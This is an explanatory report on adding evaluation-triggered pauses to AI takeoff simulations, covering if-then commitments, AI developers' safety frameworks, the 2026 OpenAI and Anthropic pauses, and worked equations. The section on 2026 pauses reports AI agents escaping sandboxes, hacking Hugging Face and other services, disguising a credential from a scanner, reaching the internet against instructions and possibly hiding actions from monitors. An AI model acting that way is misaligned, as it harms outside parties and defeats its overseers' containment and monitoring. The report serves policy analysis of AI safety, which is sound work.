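# Modelling evaluation-triggered pauses in simulations of AI takeoff

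## What is an evaluation-triggered pause, and where does it enter a takeoff simulation?

An evaluation-triggered pause is a halt in the development or use of an AI system that begins when a test shows a dangerous capability and ends once protective measures against that capability are in place. Several AI developers have published policies that include such a rule. A takeoff simulation is a computer model that calculates, step by step, how computing power, research effort and AI capability change over time as AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Forecasters use these simulations to estimate how fast AI might improve. They can also estimate how a pause would change the timeline if they add a rule for the pause to the simulation.

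### Takeoff and its feedback loop

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human experts. In his *Takeoff speeds report* for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson calls a one-month takeoff fast and a fifty-year takeoff slow. He argues that speed matters partly because a fast takeoff leaves little time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and little time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

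Takeoff could be fast because of a feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a better model shortens the wait for the next one. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recently tried to estimate this effect at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's pace of progress at about twice its historical rate, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. This uncertainty makes takeoff hard to simulate,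 because the size of the speed-up is the strength of the feedback, and 1.3 and 3 give very different takeoffs.

A simulation computes the feedback in small time steps, say a month each. Each step starts with an amount of computing power, a number of researchers and a capability index, which measures how capable the best model is. The simulation uses the index to calculate how much the AI adds to the researchers' effort, then uses the combined effort and the computing power to calculate how much algorithms improve. Multiplying the algorithms' new efficiency by the computing power used for training gives effective compute, which is the computation developers would have needed to train an equally capable model with the algorithms of a fixed year. Effective compute sets the new value of the index, and the next step starts from there with slightly faster research.

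Suppose, purely for illustration, that the index counts doublings in the length of task an AI can complete. Human researchers alone would add one doubling per step, and each point on the index raises the speed of research by a tenth of its starting value. The index starts at 0 and reaches 1 after the first step. Research then runs at 1.1 times its starting speed, so the second step brings the index to 2.1. The third step, at 1.21 times the starting speed, brings it to 3.31. After ten steps the index is 15.9, compared with 10 for human researchers alone.

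This toy loop can only accelerate. Published models also account for the fact that each improvement tends to take more research than the last. If AI gets better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If not, the acceleration dies out and further progress depends on more computing power.

### Evaluations and if-then commitments

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it usually does for customers. Developers and government institutes run such tests for skills like breaking into computer networks or helping to make weapons. A test doesn't stop development by itself, so someone has to decide beforehand what follows from the result.

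Such a decision usually takes the form of an if-then commitment, an idea that Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." Whoever makes the commitment also agrees to delay deployment, development or both if the mitigations would otherwise come too late.

His extended example concerns the risk that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so greatly increase the number of people able to build one. The "if" is a tripwire, which is met when the model can advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get such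 advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Storage matters because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

A developer who can't meet these conditions should not deploy such a model, or even store it. But a developer can't test whether a model is too dangerous to keep without first training and storing it. As Karnofsky notes, the developer therefore probably has to pause development when warning signs appear, before the tripwire is reached.

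To explain how to tell whether a model is near the tripwire, Karnofsky starts from an ideal experiment that nobody could run. It would give people of reasonable talent but no relevant expertise some basic equipment and the AI model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that has no access to the model. Researchers can approximate this with laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties but involve a harmless stand-in. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future AI model in a chat channel, find out which steps the novices most need help with, and build quicker tests from the transcripts. Most tests in use when he wrote were simpler, such as questions on chemistry and biology. These are much easier than the real task, so a poor score is some reassurance, but a good score doesn't show that the model could help a novice make the weapon. Karnofsky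 therefore allows for a buffer by having the "then" part take effect when tests suggest that the capability is close.

The pause in this example is a fallback, because a developer whose safeguards are ready when the model reaches the tripwire need not stop. A simulation therefore has to track protective work as well as capability, and compare the two. Karnofsky's tripwire also concerns one particular skill, whereas a takeoff simulation usually has a single index of general capability. Turning the tripwire into a capability threshold, a value of the index at which the commitment requires action, means assuming that the skill appears at about that level of general capability. That assumption may not hold, since a model could be excellent at software and still poor at laboratory advice, or the reverse.

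### What the pause stops

"Pause" can mean a halt to training, to deployment outside the company, or to the company's own use of the model for research. These cut the feedback loop in different places. The toy example illustrates how much this matters, starting from the point when the index is 2.1 and research runs at 1.21 times its unaided speed.

If the developer stops training for one step, the index stays at 2.1. If the developer withholds the model from customers but keeps using it in the laboratory, the index rises to 3.31, as it would have without a pause, at least until the lost revenue reduces spending on chips. If the developer stops its own researchers from using the model but lets them keep working, they add one doubling at the old human pace and the index reaches 3.1.

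A pause on outside deployment does very little to slow takeoff, though it may be the right response to a model that could help a terrorist. Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI systems improve, from impact takeoff, the speed at which they change the world. Regulation and safety concerns can hold back impact takeoff while capabilities takeoff continues. In his extreme case, regulations block almost all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, forcibly takes control.

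Proposals differ on which activity they would halt. The first option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 plan from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and Halstead belong, is a mandatory temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power for inference, which means running existing models. A company could then still serve its customers, but its best model would not improve.

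### Delays fixed in advance and rules that respond

A public swimming pool might close for the first two weeks of January every year. It might also close whenever a water sample shows too many bacteria, and reopen when a new sample comes back clean. The January closure is a fixed delay, because its dates are set in advance whatever the state of the water. The closure after a bad sample is a state-dependent rule. Nobody knows beforehand when it will begin or how long it will last, and its length depends on how quickly the staff treat the water while the pool is shut.

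Whether an evaluation-triggered pause occurs, and how long it lasts, depends on what happens in each run of a simulation (one simulated path, with one set of parameter values and random draws). If capability crosses the threshold early, when safeguards have barely been started, the pause is long. If the safeguards are finished first, no pause occurs. Subtracting twelve months of progress from every run instead models a fixed pause that happens regardless of evaluation results.

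Fixed slowdowns are still useful, and they are easier to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much delay a slowdown in compute would cause. It combines a theory of how computing power affects the length of task that AI can complete with a forecast of OpenAI's spending on compute. The slowdown is an input to the calculation, so no test result can start or end it.

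### How existing simulations treat pauses

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, spending on hardware and software research drives progress in both, and AI systems add to the research workforce as they become able to do more tasks. He mostly measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. His best guess was that training the second kind of system would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. Davidson gave deliberate slowing as one reason why takeoff might last more than five years, but this was a judgement he applied to the model's results, and he warns that his measures of impact leave out various possible delays. To imitate a training pause in a model of this kind, a modeller would have to hold the growth of research and training compute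 at zero for a while.

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), from the research group Epoch AI, is an integrated assessment model, a type that economists developed for climate change, in which a physical or technical process and the wider economy affect each other. Investment pays for the computing power to train and run more capable AI, AI automates work, and the larger economy can then invest more. In Epoch's early results, investment in computing power exceeded 10% of world output, roughly fifty times the level at the time. Because GATE's loop runs through the whole economy, a ban on outside deployment should have a much larger effect here than in the toy loop above, where it had almost none. Epoch AI also describes components that represent real-world frictions in automation. These differ from a triggered pause, which has to begin when a test gives a particular result and end when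 safeguards are ready.

The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, simulates progress inside a leading AI company in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing good directions and experiments, until it matches the best human researchers. In the third, human researchers are obsolete and AI improves itself as far as ideas and computing power allow. The AI Futures Project runs the model many times with different parameter values to get a range of dates.

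This model comes closest to having a pause setting. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes a new version that explicitly simulates the training run of the leading AI model. In earlier versions, a better algorithm raised capability at once, but in the new one developers first have to train a model with it. According to the update, this change makes takeoff somewhat slower and makes it possible to predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. A training pause is an extreme example of such a policy, but the user still has to specify when the reduction begins and ends.

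In all three cases, the core loop runs from money, computing power and research to capability and back, with no variables for evaluation results or for how much protective work is complete. To simulate an evaluation-triggered pause, a modeller has to add both variables and a rule that connects them to training.

### What "as fast as is technically feasible" leaves out

The August update also clarified whether the group's forecasts allow for non-technical slowdowns. The supplementary materials had implied that they did, but Lifland and colleagues admit that they had not thought much about it and that some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. Their forecasts from then on are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. They consider this more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are.

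The condition leaves technical and economic limits in place, such as the supply of chips, but excludes every future in which somebody chooses to go slower. The paper's example is government intervention. A company that stops training because of an if-then commitment also isn't going as fast as is technically feasible, so the condition excludes its pause.

In August, Halstead's median date for Automated Coder was January 2029. Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. If Halstead also saw an even chance of a pause that would delay it by a year, his median for the actual world would fall between January 2029 and January 2030. The published figure can't include that adjustment, so a reader who treats it as a prediction for the actual world is in effect assuming there is no chance of a pause.

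The no-slowdown condition helps anyone who wants to simulate pauses, because it supplies a set of baseline runs without them. If the parameter values already made an implicit allowance for caution, adding a pause rule would count the same slowdown twice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for roughly this kind of forecast in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show how a decision would change the outcome, and they recommend asking how the path of AI would differ under different policy choices. A forecast without slowdowns provides one side of that comparison.

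The condition has since become harder to ignore. In the group's next update, in November 2026, every author thought that an AI able to replace a company's entire staff of human researchers would more likely than not arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also called for such a slowdown, starting with an industry-wide pause. The no-slowdown baseline had also turned out to be shaky. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts. Anyone who had tested a pause rule on the August settings would have used almost entirely runs slower than the pace that METR's estimate implies.

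## What have AI developers promised, and what have their pauses looked like?

A modeller who wants to add a pause to a no-slowdown baseline can draw on two kinds of evidence: the policies in which AI developers say when they would stop, and the events of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work.

A commitment to pause has six parts: what the developer measures, the threshold, what stops once a model crosses it, who decides, what permits a restart, and which exceptions apply. A simulation needs a rule or a number for each, so the modeller has to guess any that a policy leaves out.

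### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came close to a simple rule for when to pause. It sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central sentence: this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstrips the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), a complete rewrite that dropped the pledge.

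Anthropic's old pledge was not quite as binding as it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might remove key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have meant very burdensome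 precautions or even a pause. GovAI adds that Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, led the rewrite.

The second reason is hard to model. In a simulation, capability is either above the threshold or not. Under a policy like this one, a crossing has consequences only when the company that stands to lose from the pause announces the crossing, and it could do so late even if the tests were perfect.

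Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. It has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and one concerns AI that automates research and development.

The research threshold is the important one here, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to models that cross it, and because it measures the feedback loop itself. Anthropic will consider it met in either of two cases:

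- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- AI progress reaches double the rate that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

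Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each used to improve threefold in a year, the combined gain was ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. The July revision clarified that Anthropic won't treat the threshold as crossed if overall progress is fast but constant or slowing, even if it estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI.

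This threshold is easier to put on a capability index than Karnofsky's weapons tripwire. In the toy loop, research reaches twice its unaided speed at an index of 10, which the unpaused run passes in the eighth step. The speed-up is much harder to measure in a real company. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up includes values above and below the threshold, and METR's baseline may not match the policy's.

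The policy doesn't name the tests that would settle the question. The first version called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic removed that number in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Its staff now weigh the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra reports for some new models. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if the case for continuing depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

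An appendix contains what remains of Anthropic's pause pledge. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can already make that argument. It will then wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

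A pause of the first kind can therefore end because safeguards are ready or because a rival has caught up, and the second ending requires no safety work. If a careless competitor is close behind from the start, the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay, though the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. To simulate this commitment, a modeller has to track the capability and safeguards of both Anthropic and at least one competitor.

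### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to something one could program. It tracks three areas of capability, one of which covers biology and chemistry and another cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. Only the Critical level can therefore stop training, so a simulation that halted training at High would be stricter than the policy.

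Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Like Karnofsky's tripwire, both conditions concern a particular skill rather than general capability.

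A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Work can go ahead when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a serious gap for a simulation, which needs a number for how much protective work is enough to end a pause. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to TechCrunch.

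Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, which the company had mostly written in 2023.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches one, the company must make a safety case before launching the model externally. A safety case is a detailed argument that the remaining risk is manageable. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. This rule limits use more than training, so in the toy loop it would resemble the case where researchers keep working without the new model.

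### How much discretion the policies leave

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. Under its standard, a company should make if-then commitments that pair a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable indicator of how well its controls work. The company should also promise to pause development or deployment if it can't bring its controls up to the required level, until it can.

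Most of the policies fall short of this because of their wording. Most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing, or will take them "as appropriate", and it's unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Only four of the twelve policies mention an executive risk officer or anything similar. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

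Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues concede that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain. Their scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what the companies do. Anthropic's score also predates version 3.0 of its policy and reflects an earlier version that still contained the general pledge to pause.

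California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation. A simulation that pauses in every run where capability crosses a threshold therefore models a firmer promise than most companies have made.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the first of these pauses on 20 July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which the company had made available for limited internal use. During one internal evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it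 off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub. In another task, it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. To test these changes, it replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

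A much larger incident came in July. OpenAI agents that were taking a cyber evaluation broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three halts that followed. The company immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one by one to decide which could resume. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer.

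OpenAI separately slowed development of Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack. In a 7 August statement, which appears in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, the company said that Astra's preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. On 1 September the company confirmed the Critical rating and said that the safeguards were now good enough for release.

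OpenAI's September pause followed a training run in which an agent reached the internet when it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world. It used this gap to send test questions to a public chatbot, which told it that the capital of France is Paris. It then sent 18 more questions, most of them with clues from its task. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work for its most capable models.

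| Pause at OpenAI | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What permitted the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model, disclosed 20 July | Misbehaviour in internal use and testing | Internal access to one model | Not published | New tests, training and monitoring; limited access only |
| Research clusters, July | Hugging Face attack | Frontier-model runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Varied; a significant number of Astra workloads still paused on 18 August | Separate review of each workload |
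| Reinforcement learning, disclosed 18 August | Hugging Face attack | This stage of training for the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Hardened research environments, wider monitoring |
| Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | One run | Start not published; ended 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Astra, 7 August | Evaluations that could not rule out Critical | Parts of development, and release | 25 days until OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release | Stronger protection against misuse and unauthorised actions |
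| Most capable models, September | Agent's escape to the internet on 20 September | All training, evaluation and tool-using inference for these models | 11 days | Gap closed, further attempts to break containment |

By contrast, Anthropic's public position in mid-August was that it had no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, Anthropic disclosed in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

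### Incidents started most of them

Of the six OpenAI pauses in the table, only the Astra slowdown clearly began with a capability result. The others began because a model did something its developers had tried to prevent. OpenAI cites both the Hugging Face attack and the Astra finding as reasons for its caution in August, so the test results may also have prolonged the hold on the largest run.

Some of these incidents involved evaluations, but not in the way an if-then commitment does. The Hugging Face attack happened during a cyber evaluation, and the GitHub post during a test of AI research skill. In both cases OpenAI reacted mainly to how the agents treated the limits of the test, rather than to their scores.

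A simulation whose only trigger is a capability threshold would miss most of these pauses. It needs a second trigger for incidents, which occur at random with a probability the modeller has to choose. Tests reported by OpenAI suggest that this probability depends on a model's training and containment as well as its capability. Capability matters because a better hacker can escape from more sandboxes. In the tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when OpenAI removed its production safeguards. Astra, which is much more capable, never tried. OpenAI designed these tests after the Hugging Face attack and ran them itself, so they're weak evidence about what Astra would do elsewhere.

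### What continued, and what it cost

Each of these pauses was partial. While the largest reinforcement-learning run was on hold, smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Even the September pause, the broadest of the six, applied only to the most capable models. A simulation that sets all research progress to zero during a pause will exaggerate the delay from events like these. A more realistic simulation would cut the computing power for certain kinds of training and let the rest of the research continue.

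The two training pauses with published lengths lasted 14 and 11 days. A simulation that moves in steps of a month can't represent either properly. It would have to use steps of about a week, or count only part of the normal progress for the affected month.

After work restarted, OpenAI also had to use computing power for its new monitoring. It estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. If the company had no spare chips, that power would have to come from research or from serving customers. In a simulation, safeguards like these slow progress a little even when no pause is in effect.

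### Restarts and repeat pauses

OpenAI had announced that it would have to confirm the gap was closed and do more red-teaming (deliberately trying to break its own defences) before ending the September pause. This pause therefore followed a state-dependent rule. The two-week pause in the summer may have too, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it chose the length beforehand.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company's red-teaming used its strongest models to attack the containment. According to results quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI had to repair these weaknesses too before it resumed training on 1 October, so the amount of protective work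 grew during the pause. A simulation that sets the required safeguard stock at the start of a pause and never changes it will tend to make such pauses too short.

The August restart also shows that a developer can meet its own condition for resuming training and still be wrong that resuming is safe. OpenAI resumed the large run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place, and the next escape came 23 days later. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the second pause to inadequate security upgrades after the first. A simulation that allows for errors in capability tests should also allow for errors in safeguard tests.

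The emergency procedure also had problems. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm. On 20 September the run failed to stop automatically, which caused confusion about whether it should stop at all. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. This delay hardly matters in a simulation that measures progress in weeks, but it could greatly affect the chance that an incident does serious damage.

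OpenAI also judged for itself when it could restart. Outside checks of its security are limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

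### Why these cases can't fix a model's parameters

Two pauses at one company, lasting 14 and 11 days, are very little evidence of how long a pause would last at another company or after a more serious finding. Their average of 12.5 days is therefore a weak basis for setting the length of a pause in a simulation. The cases in the table also aren't independent, since three of the six rows stem at least partly from a single attack. Companies choose what to disclose, so other pauses may have gone unreported.

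The frequency of pauses is just as uncertain. The table contains three incidents serious enough to cause one: the long-horizon model, the Hugging Face attack and the September escape. If such incidents occur at random, at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average number in a period of this length is about 0.6 to 8.8. Even this range is too narrow, because the rate was surely not constant while both the models and the security around them were changing so fast.

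The research threshold in Anthropic's policy is the one closest to takeoff, but it triggered none of the pauses in the table. A pause to contain AI that can replace a company's researchers might require security against governments and evidence about the AI's goals, both of which are much harder to achieve than closing a gap in a network filter. A modeller would do better to try pause lengths from a week to a year or more than to treat 11 days as typical.

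## How is a threshold pause written into a simulation?

The pauses of 2026 had complicated causes and partial effects, so a simpler case is easier to start with. Suppose a developer's tests are perfect, it always keeps its promise to pause, and a single capability threshold requires a fixed amount of protective work. To simulate this pause, a modeller needs a switch that turns progress on and off, a trigger for turning it off, and a condition for turning it back on.

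### The switch and the loop

The switch is a number, m, that multiplies the rate of progress. When m = 1, capability grows at the rate the simulation calculates, and when m = 0, it doesn't grow. The value of m depends on the capability index, C, and the safeguard stock, S, which measures how much protective work the developer has completed. The trigger sets m to 0 when C has reached the threshold and S is below the required amount. The resumption condition sets m back to 1 once S reaches that amount.

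```
start with C = 0, S = 0, m = 1
repeat for each step of h months:
  1. capability   grow C for h months at m × its normal rate
  2. test         has C reached the threshold?
  3. switch       if yes, and S < required amount:  m = 0
                  otherwise:                        m = 1
  4. safeguards   S = S + h × monthly safeguard work
```

Line 4 doesn't contain the switch m, which is easy to add by mistake. If the modeller also multiplied safeguard work by m, S would stop growing as soon as the pause began, and the pause would never end.

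Published models already have a loop to which a modeller could add these lines. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson's simulation has three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their output in one step determines the capital, computing power and automation available in the next, so a switch set at the end of a step would take effect in the following one, as it does above. The modeller would have to attach the switch only to software research and training, because attaching it to all three functions would stop the whole economy.

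### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. As in the earlier toy loop, C counts doublings of task length. At C = 4 the best model can do tasks 16 times as long as at the start, and at C = 10 about 1,000 times as long.

Capability, C, grows at 0.25e^(0.1C) doublings a month. Human researchers alone, with their growing supply of chips, would achieve 0.25 doublings a month, or one every four months. The factor e^(0.1C) represents the AI's help. Each doubling makes research about 10.5% faster, and these gains compound, whereas in the toy loop each doubling added a tenth of the starting speed. A doubling takes 2.7 months at C = 4 and 1.5 months at C = 10.

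To find when capability reaches a given level, divide the growth equation by e^(0.1C) and integrate from the start. This gives 10(1 − e^(−0.1C)) = 0.25t, so the run reaches C at month

t = 40(1 − e^(−0.1C)).

The formula sends C to infinity at month 40, which no real system could do, so the example stops at C = 10.

Development pauses at the threshold, C = 4, until the safeguard stock reaches 20. The stock starts at 0 and grows by 1 a month. Capability reaches the threshold at month 40(1 − e^(−0.4)) = 13.2, when the stock is also 13.2. The remaining 6.8 units take 6.8 months, so development resumes at month 20.

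| Event | Month without the rule | Month with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| C reaches 4 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Development resumes | – | 20.0 |
| C reaches 7 | 20.1 | 26.9 |
| C reaches 10 | 25.3 | 32.1 |

Every later milestone arrives 6.8 months late, exactly the length of the pause, because the run restarts from where it stopped and at the same speed. In this example, the developer gains only safeguards from the pause.

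### Choices hidden in the switch

The pauses at OpenAI left much of the research running. Values of m between 0 and 1 can represent partial pauses like these, which an on/off switch can't, but the modeller needs some way to choose the values.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers one. Gan, an economist, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability, F, runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and grows at the rate

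φ(F) × √(xK).

K is the company's computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with the help of a model at level F. Setting x to zero represents a full pause. Because of the square root, a company left with a quarter of its usual research compute still progresses at half speed. Gan chose the square root as an illustration, so the true slowdown could be larger or smaller. Gan's pauses begin on set dates and last twelve months, so attaching the equation to a capability trigger extends the published model.

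The equation can turn a real proposal into a value of m. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5% for capability research, and the group assumes that the safety work would also produce capability gains worth another 5%. In Gan's scenario an unregulated company spends half its computing power on capability research, so the minimums would cut the effective amount to 10%, a fifth of what it was. The switch m is then √0.2, or about 0.45, which means that an 80% cut in effective research compute slows progress by only about 55%.

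A ban on using AI inside the laboratory has to be simulated differently. In the worked example, it removes the factor e^(0.1C) and leaves the 0.25. This cuts progress to 67% of its normal speed at C = 4 and would cut it to 37% at C = 10, so no single value of m can represent the ban. The AI Futures Project proposes a milder version, in which companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Gan represents such a rule by replacing the current model's contribution to research with the older model's.

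A halt to outside deployment leaves m at 1, and the lost revenue reduces spending on chips only if the simulation links the two. In Gan's model, computing power grows at the same rate under every rule, so losing every customer would not slow research. A modeller who wants this halt to slow research needs a second switch, for deployment, and an equation that links sales to spending on chips.

In the next table, each of these halts lasts from month 13.2 to month 20 of the worked example, and the simulation then returns to full speed. The deployment row assumes no link between revenue and chips.

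| What stops | C at month 20 | C reaches 10 at month |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.0 | 32.1 |
| Research compute above the 70% and 25% minimums | 5.2 | 29.1 |
| All AI help with research | 5.7 | 27.9 |
| Help from models less than nine months old | 6.1 | 27.0 |
| Outside deployment | 6.9 | 25.3 |

The delay at C = 10 ranges from zero to 6.8 months. The middle column is arguably more important, because it shows that under every rule except the training halt, the company passes the threshold and keeps improving its model while the required safeguards are unfinished.

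Human ideas and new chips keep arriving even during a complete training halt, but the worked example combines them in the 0.25, and m = 0 freezes both. Gan models computing power separately and assumes it doubles every six months. At that rate, the company would have 2.2 times as much computing power after a 6.8-month pause as before it, and would restart faster than the table shows.

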